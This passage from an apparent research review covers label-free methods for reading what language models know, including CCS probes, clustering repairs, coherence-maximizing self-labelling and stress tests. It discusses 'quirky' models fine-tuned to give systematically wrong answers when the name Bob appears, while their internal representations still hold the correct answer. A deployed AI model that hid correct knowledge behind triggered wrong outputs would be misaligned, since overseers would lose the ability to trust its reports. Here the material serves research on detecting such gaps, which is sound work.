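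A probe can follow "Banana" even though both halves of a pair end in the same word, which should cancel out. Laurito and colleagues suggest that this is because the network also represents combinations of features. If the label counts as +1 for "positive" and −1 for "negative", and the last word as +1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed", their product goes from +1 to −1 between the halves of a Banana pair, and from −1 to +1 between the halves of a Shed pair. The halves always get opposite values, as the loss requires. The product also averages zero over the whole dataset, so normalisation doesn't remove it.

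Truth has the same form here. A statement about a review's sentiment is true when its label matches that sentiment, so truth is the label multiplied by the sentiment. A probe that follows Alice uses the label multiplied by her opinion. The structure of a contrast pair doesn't distinguish these two products, and the probe tends to learn whichever one the network represents more strongly.

The same reasoning exposes an assumption in the original experiments, which all used datasets with equal numbers of each answer. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* reports that CCS performs worse when one answer is more common. Suppose a network represents truth as a single number, +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. In a balanced dataset, the "yes" halves and the "no" halves both average zero, so normalisation changes nothing. The difference between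 the halves is +2 or −2, with a variance of 4. If 90% of the answers are yes, the "yes" halves average 0.8 and the "no" halves −0.8. Subtracting these averages leaves a difference of 0.4 on nine questions out of ten and −3.6 on the rest. The variance falls to 1.44, which makes CCS more likely to pick out a different feature. Someone who builds a balanced dataset has to know roughly how many answers are yes, which is another small piece of ground truth.

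Later work on the loss has mostly produced similar probes by other methods. Fry and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, found that a different loss could lead to almost the same weights, and that tuning it might raise accuracy a little. Schouten and Bloem (2025) rewrote the search as an eigenproblem, a standard type of matrix calculation that gives the solution directly. Its accuracy is similar to that of CCS, and it needs no random starting points. Whether a probe follows "Banana" would therefore no longer depend on the random seed, but this change can't by itself ensure that the probe follows truth. Canavan and colleagues (2026) found that no label-free technique they tried did reliably well on harder tests.

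### Removing distractions by clustering

If contrast-consistent search finds the most salient feature, one remedy is to remove salient features unrelated to truth. Laurito and colleagues do this by changing the normalisation step. They average the activations of the two halves of each pair, which cancels whatever differs between the halves and keeps what they share, such as the word "Banana". They then cluster similar pairs and normalise each cluster separately.

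Within a group of Banana pairs, the product of label and word is +1 for every "positive" half and −1 for every "negative" half. This product no longer varies from pair to pair, so subtracting the group's averages removes it. The product of label and sentiment still varies, because some of the reviews are positive and some negative, so truth remains after the subtraction. The organiser in the earlier essay example used the same idea when scoring long and short essays separately, but here the algorithm finds the groups, so nobody has to name the cue in advance.

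On Mistral-7B the method helped a great deal in one test and unevenly in the other:

| Distraction | CCS | CCS with clustering | PCA | PCA with clustering | Probe trained on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 53% | 77% | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's stated opinion | 56% | 77% | 68% | 69% | 85% |

The CCS figure for Alice needs careful interpretation because most of the probes that failed on Mistral-7B did not follow her opinion either. On other models, her opinion often did interfere with the probes, though less than Farquhar and colleagues had reported. Clustering did not change the effect of the prompt's wording, for which there was no separate feature to remove.

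Laurito and colleagues note that the repair assumes the average of the two halves of a pair contains no information about the right answer. This may not always hold, because both halves contain the same film review and a network could represent the review's sentiment in both. If the algorithm then grouped the pairs by sentiment, the subtraction would remove truth in the same way it removes "Banana".

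The distractions in these tests were also random. If Alice were usually right, as real experts are, 90% of the reviews she called positive might really be positive. The group of pairs in which she says "positive" would then be as lopsided as the dataset above, and normalising it would weaken the signal for truth along with the signal for her opinion. The method works best against cues that are unrelated to the truth, which are also the easiest to notice.

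### Models that err on cue

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) changed the model instead of changing the prompt as these tests did. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of twelve datasets, producing 96 models that answer correctly when the name Alice appears in the prompt and make systematic mistakes when the name is Bob. With Bob in the prompt, for example, the models trained on addition accept a total whose first digit is one too high, and those trained on capitals name the largest city in the region. A good probe should report the right answer with either name, even when the model outputs the wrong one.

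In the hardest test, the researchers trained probes only on Alice's easy questions and applied them to Bob's hard ones. They measured AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true item above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing. A probe trained to predict Bob's answers scored 0.53 on average, and one that read the right answers from Alice's prompts scored 0.87. The best method, a probe trained on contrast pairs with correct labels, recovered 75% of the gap between these two scores, and 89% when the questions were no harder than the ones it had trained on. So the models still represented the right answer in a form a simple probe could read, even while giving Bob's wrong one.

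CCS and PCA each recovered 54% of the gap when trained on the same easy questions. Label-free methods are appealing because they can also train on questions nobody can answer. But when Mallen and colleagues trained on all the questions, including Bob's hard ones, CCS recovered only 15% of the gap and PCA 36%. They conclude that these methods gain nothing directly from being unsupervised. Recovery probably fell because mixing names and difficulty levels gives the probe more salient features to follow.

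Varying the wording of the prompts caused similar trouble. On Mistral-7B, CCS recovered 67% of the gap when every prompt followed one template. With ten or more templates of different styles, it recovered nothing, while the labelled contrast-pair probe still recovered 83%. When each of the varied prompts ended with the question "Is the statement factually correct?", CCS recovered 52%, and PCA trained on all the data recovered 67%. Asking the model to consider the facts seems to make truth more salient, as the instructions about myths did for TruthfulQA. This is useful in practice, but a developer without labels couldn't tell whether a particular wording had worked.

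CCS and PCA did have one clear advantage over probes trained with labels. They rarely learned to predict what the model was about to output. Probes trained with labels sometimes did, particularly in the model's later layers, so their answers switched to match Bob's errors when Bob's name appeared. If CCS and PCA worked on Alice's questions, they usually worked on Bob's too. Mallen and colleagues suggest building this tendency into a method that also uses labels.

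### Whose beliefs does a probe find?

Real datasets are unlikely to contain a stray word like "Banana", and Farquhar and colleagues worry more about the consistent beliefs of people and characters, which a model may represent because they help it predict text. A probe's output might then match what a well-informed person would say. The probe would appear to work until it was used on questions where the model had information that such a person lacked.

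Their own experiments support this worry less than they seem to. As they acknowledge, a probe that appears to follow Alice's stated opinion might only be detecting whether "positive" or "negative" appears twice in the prompt, which requires no representation of anyone's beliefs. The prompts are also ambiguous. In the test with companies, the probe has to judge a statement about which choice Alice says, so a probe that gives her wrong answer is arguably right about that statement. In the test with reviews, the prompt states that everyone copies Alice, and then has a speaker say "I think it is positive". None of the experiments shows a probe following one character's views across a range of subjects.

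The quirky models provide the best evidence on the other side, since CCS and PCA probes seldom followed Bob's answers even when the prompt named him. But these models are built so that the right answers are the ones Alice gives, so a probe that always reported what Alice would say would score perfectly. The experiment usefully shows that a probe's output need not depend on the character in the prompt, but it cannot distinguish what the model knows from what a reliable character would say.

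Another approach is to check whether a feature affects the model's behaviour. *MechELK* (2026) locates features that seem to carry knowledge and uses causal tests to separate them from accidental correlations. It reports finding hidden knowledge in 78.3% of cases where a model's answer was wrong or evasive. Tests like these should help exclude "Banana", assuming the word doesn't influence how the model judges a review. They are less likely to exclude Alice's opinion, because a model that imitates her relies on it to answer.

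Burns argued in 2022 that there should be few belief-like features, so researchers could list them all and then identify the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short. Even with a short list, researchers would have to choose the right feature, and a few correct answers would help a lot. If the model's knowledge and a character's beliefs disagree on 5% of the questions that people can answer, then 59 labelled questions chosen at random have a 95% chance of including at least one disagreement.

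Labels can't distinguish a feature that represents truth from one that represents human opinion if the two disagree only on questions that nobody can answer, which are the questions that motivated the method. Confidence doesn't reliably distinguish them either. A probe reading the human-opinion feature might assign low confidence where people are ignorant, but people are often confident about things they have wrong, and if the feature represented their opinions accurately, the probe's confidence would be high there too.

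## Fine-tuning on labels chosen for coherence

Internal coherence maximization (ICM) ties the answers to different questions together, which the CCS loss does not do. Wen and colleagues search for labels that a pretrained model can predict from one another, then fine-tune the model on them. If 99 labels are correct and the model can detect what they have in common, an incorrect hundredth label will be harder to predict from the others than a correct one.

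### The score

Suppose the task is to judge proposed solutions to maths problems. Each item is a claim that a solution is right, and its label is "True" or "False". To measure how predictable one label is, ICM puts the other claims and their labels into the prompt as examples and reads off the probability that the model gives to the remaining label. Mutual predictability is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities:

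P(D) = Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other claims with their labels)

Here D is the labelled set, xᵢ is a claim and yᵢ is its label. A label that the model predicts with certainty contributes 0, and every other label contributes a negative number.

The second part of the score, I(D), counts the labels that contradict one another. Wen and colleagues use one rule for each type of task. If a question has several proposed answers, two different answers cannot both be true. If the task is to compare two responses, "A is better than B" contradicts "B is better than A". The total score is

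U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D)

where the weight α is normally 50. The researchers lower it to 20 or 30 if the search rejects too many labels.

They illustrate the score with two pairs of opposing claims. One pair disagrees about whether honesty or lying is more harmless, and the other about whether writing correct code or cheating on a program's tests is more harmless. The comparison rule allows four ways to label these claims. Two are mixed, such as favouring both honesty and cheating, and no single idea of harmlessness predicts those labels well. Of the other two, one favours honesty and correct code, and the other favours lying and cheating. Logical consistency doesn't distinguish these two, but the model can because it already associates the word "harmless" with honesty, an association that a CCS probe doesn't have.

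### The search

A set of 2,560 claims has 2²⁵⁶⁰ possible labellings, so ICM can't try them all. It builds up a good one step by step:

1. Choose eight claims, label them at random and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick another claim, giving strong preference to unlabelled claims that have a logical connection to a labelled one.
3. Give it the label that the model finds more likely in view of the current labels.
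4. If the new label contradicts an old one, try every consistent combination for the two claims and take the one with the highest score.
5. Keep the changes if the total score has risen. If it has fallen by an amount d, keep them with probability e^(−d/T) and otherwise undo them.

The search then returns to step 2, where it may pick a claim that already has a label and correct it. The temperature T equals 10 / (1 + 0.99 × log n) at iteration n. With natural logarithms, the search accepts a fall of 5 points with a probability of 61% at the first iteration, 6% at the hundredth and 2% at the thousandth. This method, called simulated annealing, is more likely to accept bad moves early on so that the search can escape from a poor start.

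Each added label adds its own logarithm, which is negative, to the sum. Unless the label also removes contradictions, it raises the score only if it makes the existing labels predictable enough to outweigh that negative term. A correct label can do this by clarifying the idea the labels share.

With no starting labels, the model doesn't understand the task well enough and guesses. When Wen and colleagues started by labelling every claim, either at random or with the model's direct answers, the search often got stuck. Starting from eight wrong labels caused only a moderate drop in accuracy on TruthfulQA, because the search corrected many of the mistakes. This is encouraging, since eight wrong labels could easily have led the search to a completely flipped labelling.

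### Why identical labels score so well

Mutual predictability rewards labels that are easy to predict, even if the model can predict them without reading the claims. For example, 50 comparisons, each stated in both directions, make 100 claims, half of them true. If the model gives each correct label a probability of 0.9 when the other 99 labels are correct, the log probabilities sum to 100 × log 0.9, or −10.5. If every claim is labeled "True" instead, and the model gives "True" a probability of 0.99 after 99 examples of it, the sum is −1.0, which is a much better score.

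The sum doesn't correct for how predictable each label would be without its claim. The Dasgupta-Ghosh rule avoids the same problem by subtracting chance agreement. The equivalent here would be to subtract the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the label given the other labels but not the claim. The correct labels would then score log 0.9 − log 0.5, or 0.59 each, and the identical labels would score zero.

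Experiments confirm that models behave roughly as this example assumes. In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) gave six small pretrained models eight examples that all had the same label, followed by an item that belonged to the other category. Accuracy was at most 12%, compared with 51% to 86% when the examples had balanced labels. When every example had the meaningless label "foo", the models gave "foo" a probability of more than 92%. One model's accuracy dropped abruptly, from 42% when seven of the eight labels were the same to 0% when all eight were.

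Penalising contradictions may not be enough to prevent this. In the example with 100 claims, labelling everything "True" creates 50 contradictory pairs, and the formula counts each pair twice, so the penalty is 100. At a weight of 50, the identical labels score −50 − 100 = −150, while the correct labels score −527. The identical labels score higher at any weight above about 10. Wen and colleagues found that maximising the score alone still left many contradictions, so they added the repair step.

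How much the rules matter depends on the task. Without them, the search almost always ended up giving every comparison of chatbot responses the same label, but it rarely ended with identical labels on TruthfulQA.

### What each rule excludes

| Labelling | Two different answers cannot both be true | "A over B" contradicts "B over A" |
|---|---|---|
| Everything true | Excluded if any question has two different answers | Excluded |
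| Everything false | Allowed | Excluded only if one of the two claims must be true |
| Every correct label flipped | Excluded only if some question has two different wrong answers | Allowed |
| Labels that follow a cue | Allowed if the cue favours at most one answer per question | Allowed if the cue always favours one of the two responses |

The rule about answers allows everything to be labelled "False", since a question may have no correct answer among those offered. The search has to rely on its mixed starting labels to avoid that labelling. For comparisons, Wen and colleagues state the rule as "the two claims can't both be true", which would also allow both to be false, but their worked example requires the two labels to differ.

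Neither rule excludes cues such as length or authorship. When two responses differ in length, "the longer response is better" favours the same one in either order. "Alice's answer is right" marks one answer per question as true. The comparison rule does exclude a preference for whichever response comes first, because that preference would make both "A over B" and "B over A" true. If ICM avoids flipped labels or cues such as length, that must come from the model's understanding of the task, not from the rules.

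### Accuracy on benchmarks

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on four tasks with Meta's Llama 3.1 models. In GSM8K, the model judges proposed solutions to school maths problems. In Alpaca, it decides which of two chatbot responses is more helpful and harmless. The other two tasks are TruthfulQA and the gender test with pairs of blog posts. The last column of the table gives the accuracy after training or prompting with the benchmark's correct labels or, for Alpaca, with labels from one person per item.

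| Task | Direct question | CCS | Labels from GPT-4o | ICM | Correct or human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 48% | 67.0% | 75.1% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 60% | 63.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Alpaca | 50% | 53.0% | 65.2% | 68.0% | 65.5% |
| Author's gender | about 65% | – | 77.0% | 79.7% | 80.5% |

ICM came within about one percentage point of the correct labels on three tasks and beat the human labels on Alpaca. ICM scored 79.7% on the gender task, far above the 60% that people scored. The Alpaca test answers are the majority view of four people, so ICM predicted a group's preferences better than labels from single annotators did. This doesn't make it more accurate than people in general.

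Wen and colleagues at first thought these results too good to be true. They repeated the search on a copy of the data without the labels, and one of them reproduced the findings with separate code. But *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (2026) points out a leak in the TruthfulQA test that such a check could miss. The consistency rule required answers to a question to share a label exactly when the benchmark gave them the same label, which is stricter than requiring that two different answers cannot both be true. A question with six answers has 64 possible labellings, and this rule leaves two. If the model is sure about one answer, it gets the other five right as well. The 90.9% therefore depends partly on ground truth.

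The direct-question figures also make the improvement look larger than it was. The prompts ended with a stray space, which in ordinary text usually comes before a number, so the model was less likely to continue with a word. With a different prompt format, the later researchers got about 75% on the gender task by asking directly and about 78% with correct labels, which leaves only about three points for any method to gain.

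Wen and colleagues also tested whether any labels of similar accuracy would have worked equally well. They compared ICM's labels with equally accurate labels containing random errors, using each set as examples in prompts. ICM's labels always worked substantially better. A plausible reason is that ICM's errors, unlike random ones, fit the model's own idea of the task. This helps when that idea is nearly right, but it should also make systematic mistakes easier to learn than random ones.

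### Training an assistant

For a more realistic test, Wen and colleagues trained a reward model, which scores responses during reinforcement learning. They used the pretrained version of Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet to label which response in each of 5,000 pairs was more helpful, harmless and honest. They then trained two assistants for 250,000 episodes each, one with this reward model and the other with a reward model based on high-quality human labels.

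The two assistants scored about equally on average. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code. Wen and colleagues suspect that the human labels were more accurate in those last two areas. These are also the areas where a response is most clearly right or wrong, so the average is weak evidence about truth. Another Anthropic reward model produced the scores, so they measure how highly it rated the responses, not how many answers were correct.

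ICM did less well in direct tests of the reward models. With 5,000 examples, human labels produced a better reward model for Claude 4 Sonnet on average than ICM did. This reward model was right 66% of the time on two difficult sets of questions, one on chat and one on maths, while most others were close to guessing. But when only 512 human labels were available, ICM beat them by 6% for Claude 4 Sonnet and 15.2% for the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku.

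The first version of Wen and colleagues' paper reported a clearer success with weaker models. A reward model trained on ICM's labels reached 75.0% accuracy, compared with 72.2% for one trained on human labels, and the assistant trained with it won 60% of its comparisons with the human-supervised assistant. Both were far behind the released Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had much more training and won 92% of its comparisons with the human-supervised assistant. The two versions suggest that good human labels become more useful relative to ICM as the model gets stronger, at least while people can still judge the answers.

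The Claude 4 Sonnet experiment did not use the search described above, because thousands of long responses don't fit into one prompt. The model first labelled all the data directly, and the researchers split the data into groups. For each group, they trained a copy of the model on the other groups and used it to relabel that one. In each contradictory pair, the label that the model was more confident about determined the other. The researchers then combined the new labels, trained on them and repeated the process. This variant never calculates the total score or rejects a label for lowering it, so its success is evidence for repeated self-labelling with a consistency rule more than for the original search.

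### Which concept the labels follow

ICM didn't find the rule about poems that mention the sun, which is reassuring evidence that it doesn't adopt an arbitrary rule just because the rule is coherent. But no poem was objectively better, so the test didn't compare truth with a false alternative. Chance accuracy could also mean either that ICM found no pattern or that it labelled the poems consistently by rhyme or mood, which would match the sun rule half the time. Nor can the test show what would happen if a wrong idea were closely connected with the task in the model's training data, as a common misconception is with the word "true".

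Wen, Ankner and colleagues accept in *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a shorter account of the method, that people still have to supply a task description. Later experiments suggest that this description largely determines which concept ICM finds. In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) used ICM to label survey questions as people from a particular country or American political group would answer them. They then gave a chat model these labels as examples and asked it to predict the group's answers to new questions. The model was right 71.7% of the time for countries and 81.9% for political groups, compared with 71.2% and 81.0% when the examples had the real survey answers.

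The same procedure can therefore produce a Democrat's labels or a Republican's, depending on whom the prompt names. Where the two disagree on a question of fact, at most one set can be true. Mahbub and colleagues also repeated the comparison using labels with random errors, which were equally accurate but less coherent. These labels did about eight points worse on both surveys, and for countries they were no better than giving no examples. But ICM gave no significant improvement for Nigeria, Russia or American independents, and it made predictions for Brazil worse. With one small model, its examples lowered performance on three of the four datasets.

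Results on moral questions are similar. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applied ICM to everyday moral judgements with four pretrained models. ICM's labels matched those of human annotators at least 81% of the time, and fine-tuning on them worked about as well as fine-tuning on human labels, or slightly better. On another benchmark, the smallest Llama model's accuracy rose from 65% to 86% on commonsense judgements but only from 52% to 60% on judging which of two outcomes was more pleasant. The answers counted as correct are people's opinions, so the results show that ICM can recover widely shared views, whether or not those views are right.

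When a task description can be read in more than one way, ICM may label examples by whichever contrast is most prominent. In an online discussion of the work by Wen and colleagues, someone who had tried to reproduce it reported running ICM on a set of moral dilemmas. According to the model's own explanation, it had separated options that showed restraint and self-care from those that showed assertive, duty-bound risk-taking. This is an anecdote, and a model's explanation of its own labelling may be wrong, but such a division would be coherent without identifying which option is right.

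### What a theory of coherence can guarantee

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, give a mathematical account of why such methods work. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of its joint probability under the pretrained model, which predicts each answer given the ones before it. They conclude that the supervision comes from the pretrained model itself, and that the guarantee is strongest when that model's probabilities are close to those of the process that generates the correct answers. Where human writing is systematically wrong, a model trained to predict it may approximate that process poorly.

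Their accuracy guarantee also requires some labelled examples. It bounds the difference between accuracy on N labelled questions and accuracy on all questions, and the bound grows to infinity as N approaches zero. With no labels, they conjecture when the search would still reach the same solution.

One of their examples shows that the most coherent answers may not be the most accurate. Suppose 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The other 70% split evenly among four combinations: mustard or something else on burgers, with ketchup or something else on fries. Each of these four has a 17.5% share, so mayonnaise on both is the most probable pair. But for burgers alone, "mustard" is right 35% of the time and "mayonnaise" only 30%.

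ICM's sum favours mayonnaise even more strongly. The model predicts each label from all the others, so the sum leaves out how likely the first answer was to begin with. In this example, everyone who puts mayonnaise on burgers also puts it on fries, and vice versa, so both logarithms are zero, the best possible score. The score would be the same if only 1% of people used mayonnaise on both, although one of the other pairs would then have a higher joint probability. A small, closed set of beliefs that strongly imply one another can therefore get an excellent ICM score even if the model assigns the whole set a low probability. Identical labels can score well for the same reason. Qiu and colleagues note a parallel in philosophy, where critics worry that mutual support among beliefs is circular.

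### Repeated self-labelling

*Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* tests which parts of ICM are necessary. Its main alternative, bootstrapping, drops the score and the search:

1. Ask the model directly for labels on a random part of the data.
2. Put eight of these predictions into a prompt as examples, four labelled true and four false, and have the model label another part of the data.
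3. Use the new predictions as examples in a longer prompt, here with up to 128 of them, to answer the test questions.

A consistent version also repairs contradictions after each round. For each maths problem, for instance, if the highest-scoring solution has a truth score above zero, it marks that solution and any others with the same answer as true. It marks all other solutions false.

The researchers measured how much each method closed the gap between asking the model directly and giving it examples with correct labels. Consistent bootstrapping closed 83% to 100% of it, depending on the dataset. When they fine-tuned the model on the labels instead of using them as examples, the method closed 91% to 99% of the corresponding gap. Even two examples with random labels closed 53% to 93%, because they showed the model the format and subject of the task. On Alpaca, one example with a random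 label came within one point of using correct labels, so success there is very weak evidence of a labelling method's quality. GSM8K is more informative because random labels reached at most about 61% there, while correct labels reached about 68%.

Bootstrapping also takes much less computation than ICM. To decide whether to keep one new label, ICM must recalculate the predictability of every label it already has. Labelling n claims therefore takes at least about n²/2 runs of the model, or roughly 33,000 for 256 claims and 3.3 million for 2,560. ICM took hours to label 256 claims with a 70-billion-parameter model on four powerful chips. Bootstrapping took about 40 minutes to label 1,000 claims with prompts of up to 128 examples, and a few minutes with up to 32. Canavan and colleagues likewise describe bootstrapping's labels as similar in accuracy to ICM's, though bootstrapping does worse when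 another feature is more salient than truth.

These results leave it unclear whether mutual predictability itself matters much. Bootstrapping doesn't calculate it, but predicting new labels from old ones probably increases it anyway. Choosing equal numbers of true and false examples also keeps the labels from all becoming identical, without needing a logical rule. But this choice suits roughly balanced datasets like these, so it relies on a little information about the correct answers.

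The same researchers couldn't reproduce ICM's results with its official code, although Wen and colleagues confirmed that the settings were right. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had covered all 256 examples. On the gender task, it rose to about 65% and drifted back to 60%. Other researchers told them of similar problems. The method did work for Mahbub and colleagues and for Alizadeh and colleagues. Mahbub and colleagues ran the search from several random starts and kept the labelling with the highest score, which may have helped. But someone without correct labels can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so they wouldn't know when to stop the search.

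More data didn't help self-labelling much either. When the researchers increased the training sets from about 2,000 to about 30,000 examples, fine-tuning on correct labels gained around ten points. Most of the self-labelling methods gained nothing, and some collapsed to 50–55% accuracy within one or two passes through the data. Fixing the labels at the start prevented the collapse, but the extra data still brought no improvement. The researchers suggest that large sets of correct labels give a model new information, while self-labelling can only use information the model already has. They did not run ICM at this scale.

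## Stress tests of unsupervised elicitation

The benchmarks behind these results suit label-free methods unusually well. In GSM8K, correctness is probably the most prominent difference between the proposed solutions, roughly half of them are right, and every problem has a definite answer. Canavan and colleagues, who also ran the bootstrapping experiments, argue that many real tasks lack these properties. People would want unsupervised elicitation for tasks such as catching rare misconduct by an AI system or judging an unsettled research question. In such tasks, another feature may be more prominent than truth, almost all the examples may have the same label, and the model may not know enough to answer. The researchers built datasets with each of these difficulties, and no method did reliably well on any of them.

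### What the tests compared

The tests covered both label-free methods and easy-to-hard generalization, which trains a model on an easy labelled task in the hope that the behaviour carries over to a hard unlabelled one. The easy task was judging whether one number is larger than another.

| Method | How it judges a claim | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompting | Asks the model directly | None |
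| Bootstrapped few-shot prompting | Gives the model its own earlier answers as examples | None |
| CCS | Trains a probe to give the halves of each contrast pair confident, opposite scores | None |
| PCA | Uses the direction along which the halves differ most | None |
| Easy-to-hard probe | Trains a probe on the number comparisons | Easy task |
| Ensemble | Adds up the scores of 128 or 256 probes | None or easy task |
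| Hybrid | Trains one probe on the CCS loss and the number comparisons together | Easy task |

For comparison, the researchers added prompts with random labels, probes with random weights, and prompts and probes with correct labels. They used bootstrapped prompting in place of ICM. The models were the pretrained 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, and they had to answer without writing out any reasoning. A current model that can reason first would solve the maths problems easily, so the changes in accuracy are more informative than the accuracy itself.

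The probes also got help that a real user wouldn't have. The researchers read activations from the layer where CCS had worked best on ordinary GSM8K. Like Burns and colleagues, they used the correct answers to decide whether a high score from each label-free probe meant true or false.

### Adding a distraction

For the main distraction test, each prompt contained a maths problem, one correct solution and one incorrect solution, and the method had to pick the better one. The prompt also included an answer attributed to a professor, which matched one of the two solutions at random. In other versions, the researchers added exclamation marks, question marks and full stops to one solution, or rewrote it in the past or future tense.

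The professor's opinion lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points on the 8-billion-parameter model. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their normal accuracy with the extra punctuation, and within 2 points with the changed tense. The clustering repair that had helped CCS with random words made no appreciable difference with the professor's opinion.

Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor did the most damage because that feature is the most salient. This is plausible, but they didn't measure salience separately, so their only evidence for it is the damage itself. It's also unclear how far following the professor counts as an error. Professors are usually right about school maths, and a model that can't compute the answer in one step has no evidence that this professor is right only half the time. A probe that follows the professor may therefore be reading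 the model's best guess.

This objection doesn't apply to the test on LIAR, a set of political statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact, because nobody planted an opinion in the prompt. Each statement has one label for factual correctness and another for political leaning, and the two are uncorrelated. Every method mostly tracked political leaning when the prompt was about whether a statement was left-wing, as it should. But all except the PCA ensembles still tracked leaning more closely than correctness when the prompt was about whether the statement was factually correct.

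Many of the statements may depend on details that a small model doesn't know, which would explain low accuracy on correctness. But if the model only lacked knowledge, its guesses would be unrelated to politics.

Civil Comments, a collection of comments from news sites, gave a similar result. The prompt asked either whether a comment was toxic or whether it was sexually explicit. Even when it asked about sexual content, the answers from every method except bootstrapped prompting matched the toxicity labels about as well as the sexual content labels, or better. But bootstrapped prompting had failed on LIAR, while the PCA ensembles, which had done better there, failed on Civil Comments. Someone without labels couldn't have known which method to trust on which dataset.

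In the ICM experiments, the task description largely determined which concept the labels followed. On LIAR and Civil Comments, the prompts clearly named the desired concept, but for most methods this was not enough to outweigh a more salient concept.

### Lopsided training data

Normalisation weakens the signal for truth when one answer dominates the training set. If every solution is wrong, every "yes" half is false and every "no" half is true, so subtracting the averages should remove the signal completely. The same should happen if every solution is correct.

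Only half of this prediction held. Canavan and colleagues varied the share of correct GSM8K solutions in the training set from 0% to 100%. Compared with training on a balanced set, CCS and PCA did significantly worse when all the solutions were correct, but about as well or better when all were wrong.

This reasoning treats the two cases as symmetric, so it must leave something out. Perhaps wrong solutions vary more in how wrong they look to the model, since some contain blatant mistakes and others subtle ones. The subtraction would not remove this variation. A user couldn't exploit the result anyway, because choosing a training set of wrong solutions requires knowing which ones are wrong.

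The methods did worse at ranking harmless sequences of computer commands above harmful ones. When at least 99% of the training sequences were harmless, only the easy-to-hard probe exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. That probe doesn't train on those sequences, and it reached 0.87 with the larger model but 0.67 with the smaller one.

Class imbalance is much less of a problem with a few correct labels. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) tested probes trained on labelled examples for tasks such as spam detection. With one to ten examples of the rare class, adding many examples of the common class instead of keeping the classes equal raised the AUROC of the best probes by about 0.05 on average, but it made almost no difference with 50 to 150 rare examples.

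### Questions without a right answer

A good method should also give low confidence to claims that the model can't settle. To test this on the 70-billion-parameter model, Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8K solutions with political opinions, such as the view that the right to bear arms is a fundamental part of personal liberty. They used a language model to reword the opinions so that none contained an objectively right or wrong claim. The opinions stand in for questions that are too vague or too hard for the model. Ideally, correct solutions would get high truth scores, wrong solutions would get low ones, and opinions would fall in between.

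They measured this with a quantity they call relative confidence. Let M be the truth scores of the maths solutions, P those of the political opinions, and X an equal mixture of the two. Then

relative confidence = ½ Var(M) / Var(X)

Var(X) = ½ Var(M) + ½ Var(P) + ¼ (mean of M − mean of P)²

Here Var is the variance, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. Relative confidence is thus the share of the total spread that comes from differences among the maths solutions. Suppose half the solutions are correct and score +2, and the other half are wrong and score −2. Relative confidence then depends on the opinions as follows:

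| Scores of the political opinions | Relative confidence |
|---|---|
| All 0 | 100% |
| Half +1, half −1 | 80% |
| Half +2, half −2 | 50% |
| All +4 | 33% |

Relative confidence doesn't depend on whether the maths scores are right, so the researchers also reported the AUROC on the maths solutions. Some methods had an AUROC above 0.8, but every label-free and easy-to-hard method had a relative confidence below 60%. If the two sets of scores have the same average, a figure below 60% means the scores for opinions spread at least 82% as widely as those for maths.

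The methods failed in different ways. CCS mostly separated the maths from the politics. Bootstrapped prompting was accurate on the maths but classified all the liberal answers as correct. One of the PCA ensembles was simply less accurate on the maths.

Some of this overconfidence comes from how the methods are designed. The CCS loss penalises a probability of 0.5, which is the appropriate output for a claim with no right answer, and bootstrapping has to label each example true or false. The probe trained on correct labels did well, but its training gave every opinion a target of 0.5, which required someone to identify the opinions beforehand.

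Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that mixing school maths with political opinions is unrealistic and made it easy for some methods to sort claims by dataset. Sorting by dataset might be rarer in a set of similar research questions where only some have answers. The failure of bootstrapped prompting seems more likely to carry over to such a set, since it involved treating opinions as ordinary facts.

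### Combining probes and adding easy labels

Truth may be among the most salient features even if it isn't the most salient one. An ensemble collects many probes, either random ones or the leading PCA directions, in the hope that some track truth. The remaining problem is how much weight to give each probe.

One version uses consensus to add probes one at a time, giving each a weight of +1 if it agrees with the current ensemble on more than half of the examples, and −1 otherwise. The negative weight stops opposite probes from cancelling out. However, if many of the probes partly track political leaning, they will reinforce one another as readily as probes that partly track truth.

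The other version weights each probe by its AUROC on the number comparisons. The weight is proportional to e^(10 × AUROC), so a probe with an AUROC of 0.9 gets about 55 times the weight of one at chance. But if the other 127 probes in an ensemble are all at chance, the good one still gets only about 30% of the total weight. Probes whose scores vary more also have more influence on the sum. Rescaling all the probes to the same variance lowered accuracy in the test with the professor.

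The hybrid method trains a single probe on a weighted sum of the CCS loss and the probe's errors on the number comparisons, which are the easy task. The CCS loss is supposed to find features that matter in the hard task, and the easy labels are supposed to exclude those unrelated to truth. But the easy labels can only exclude features that vary in the easy task. No professor appears in the number comparisons, so a probe that tracks both truth and the professor's opinion can do as well on them as one that tracks only truth. The CCS loss may then favour the probe that tracks both.

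Both ideas sometimes improved on the existing methods, but neither worked reliably across the datasets or prevented overconfidence on political opinions. Ensembling made the probes more robust to some distractions, most clearly on LIAR.

Other studies show that probes trained with labels can generalize unpredictably from easy cases to hard ones. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple factual statements. In some early layers, these probes were nearly perfect on such statements but had an AUROC close to 0 on negated versions, meaning that they ranked false statements above true ones. The problem disappeared in the middle layers. A developer with labels only for the simple statements would have had no reason to avoid those early layers.

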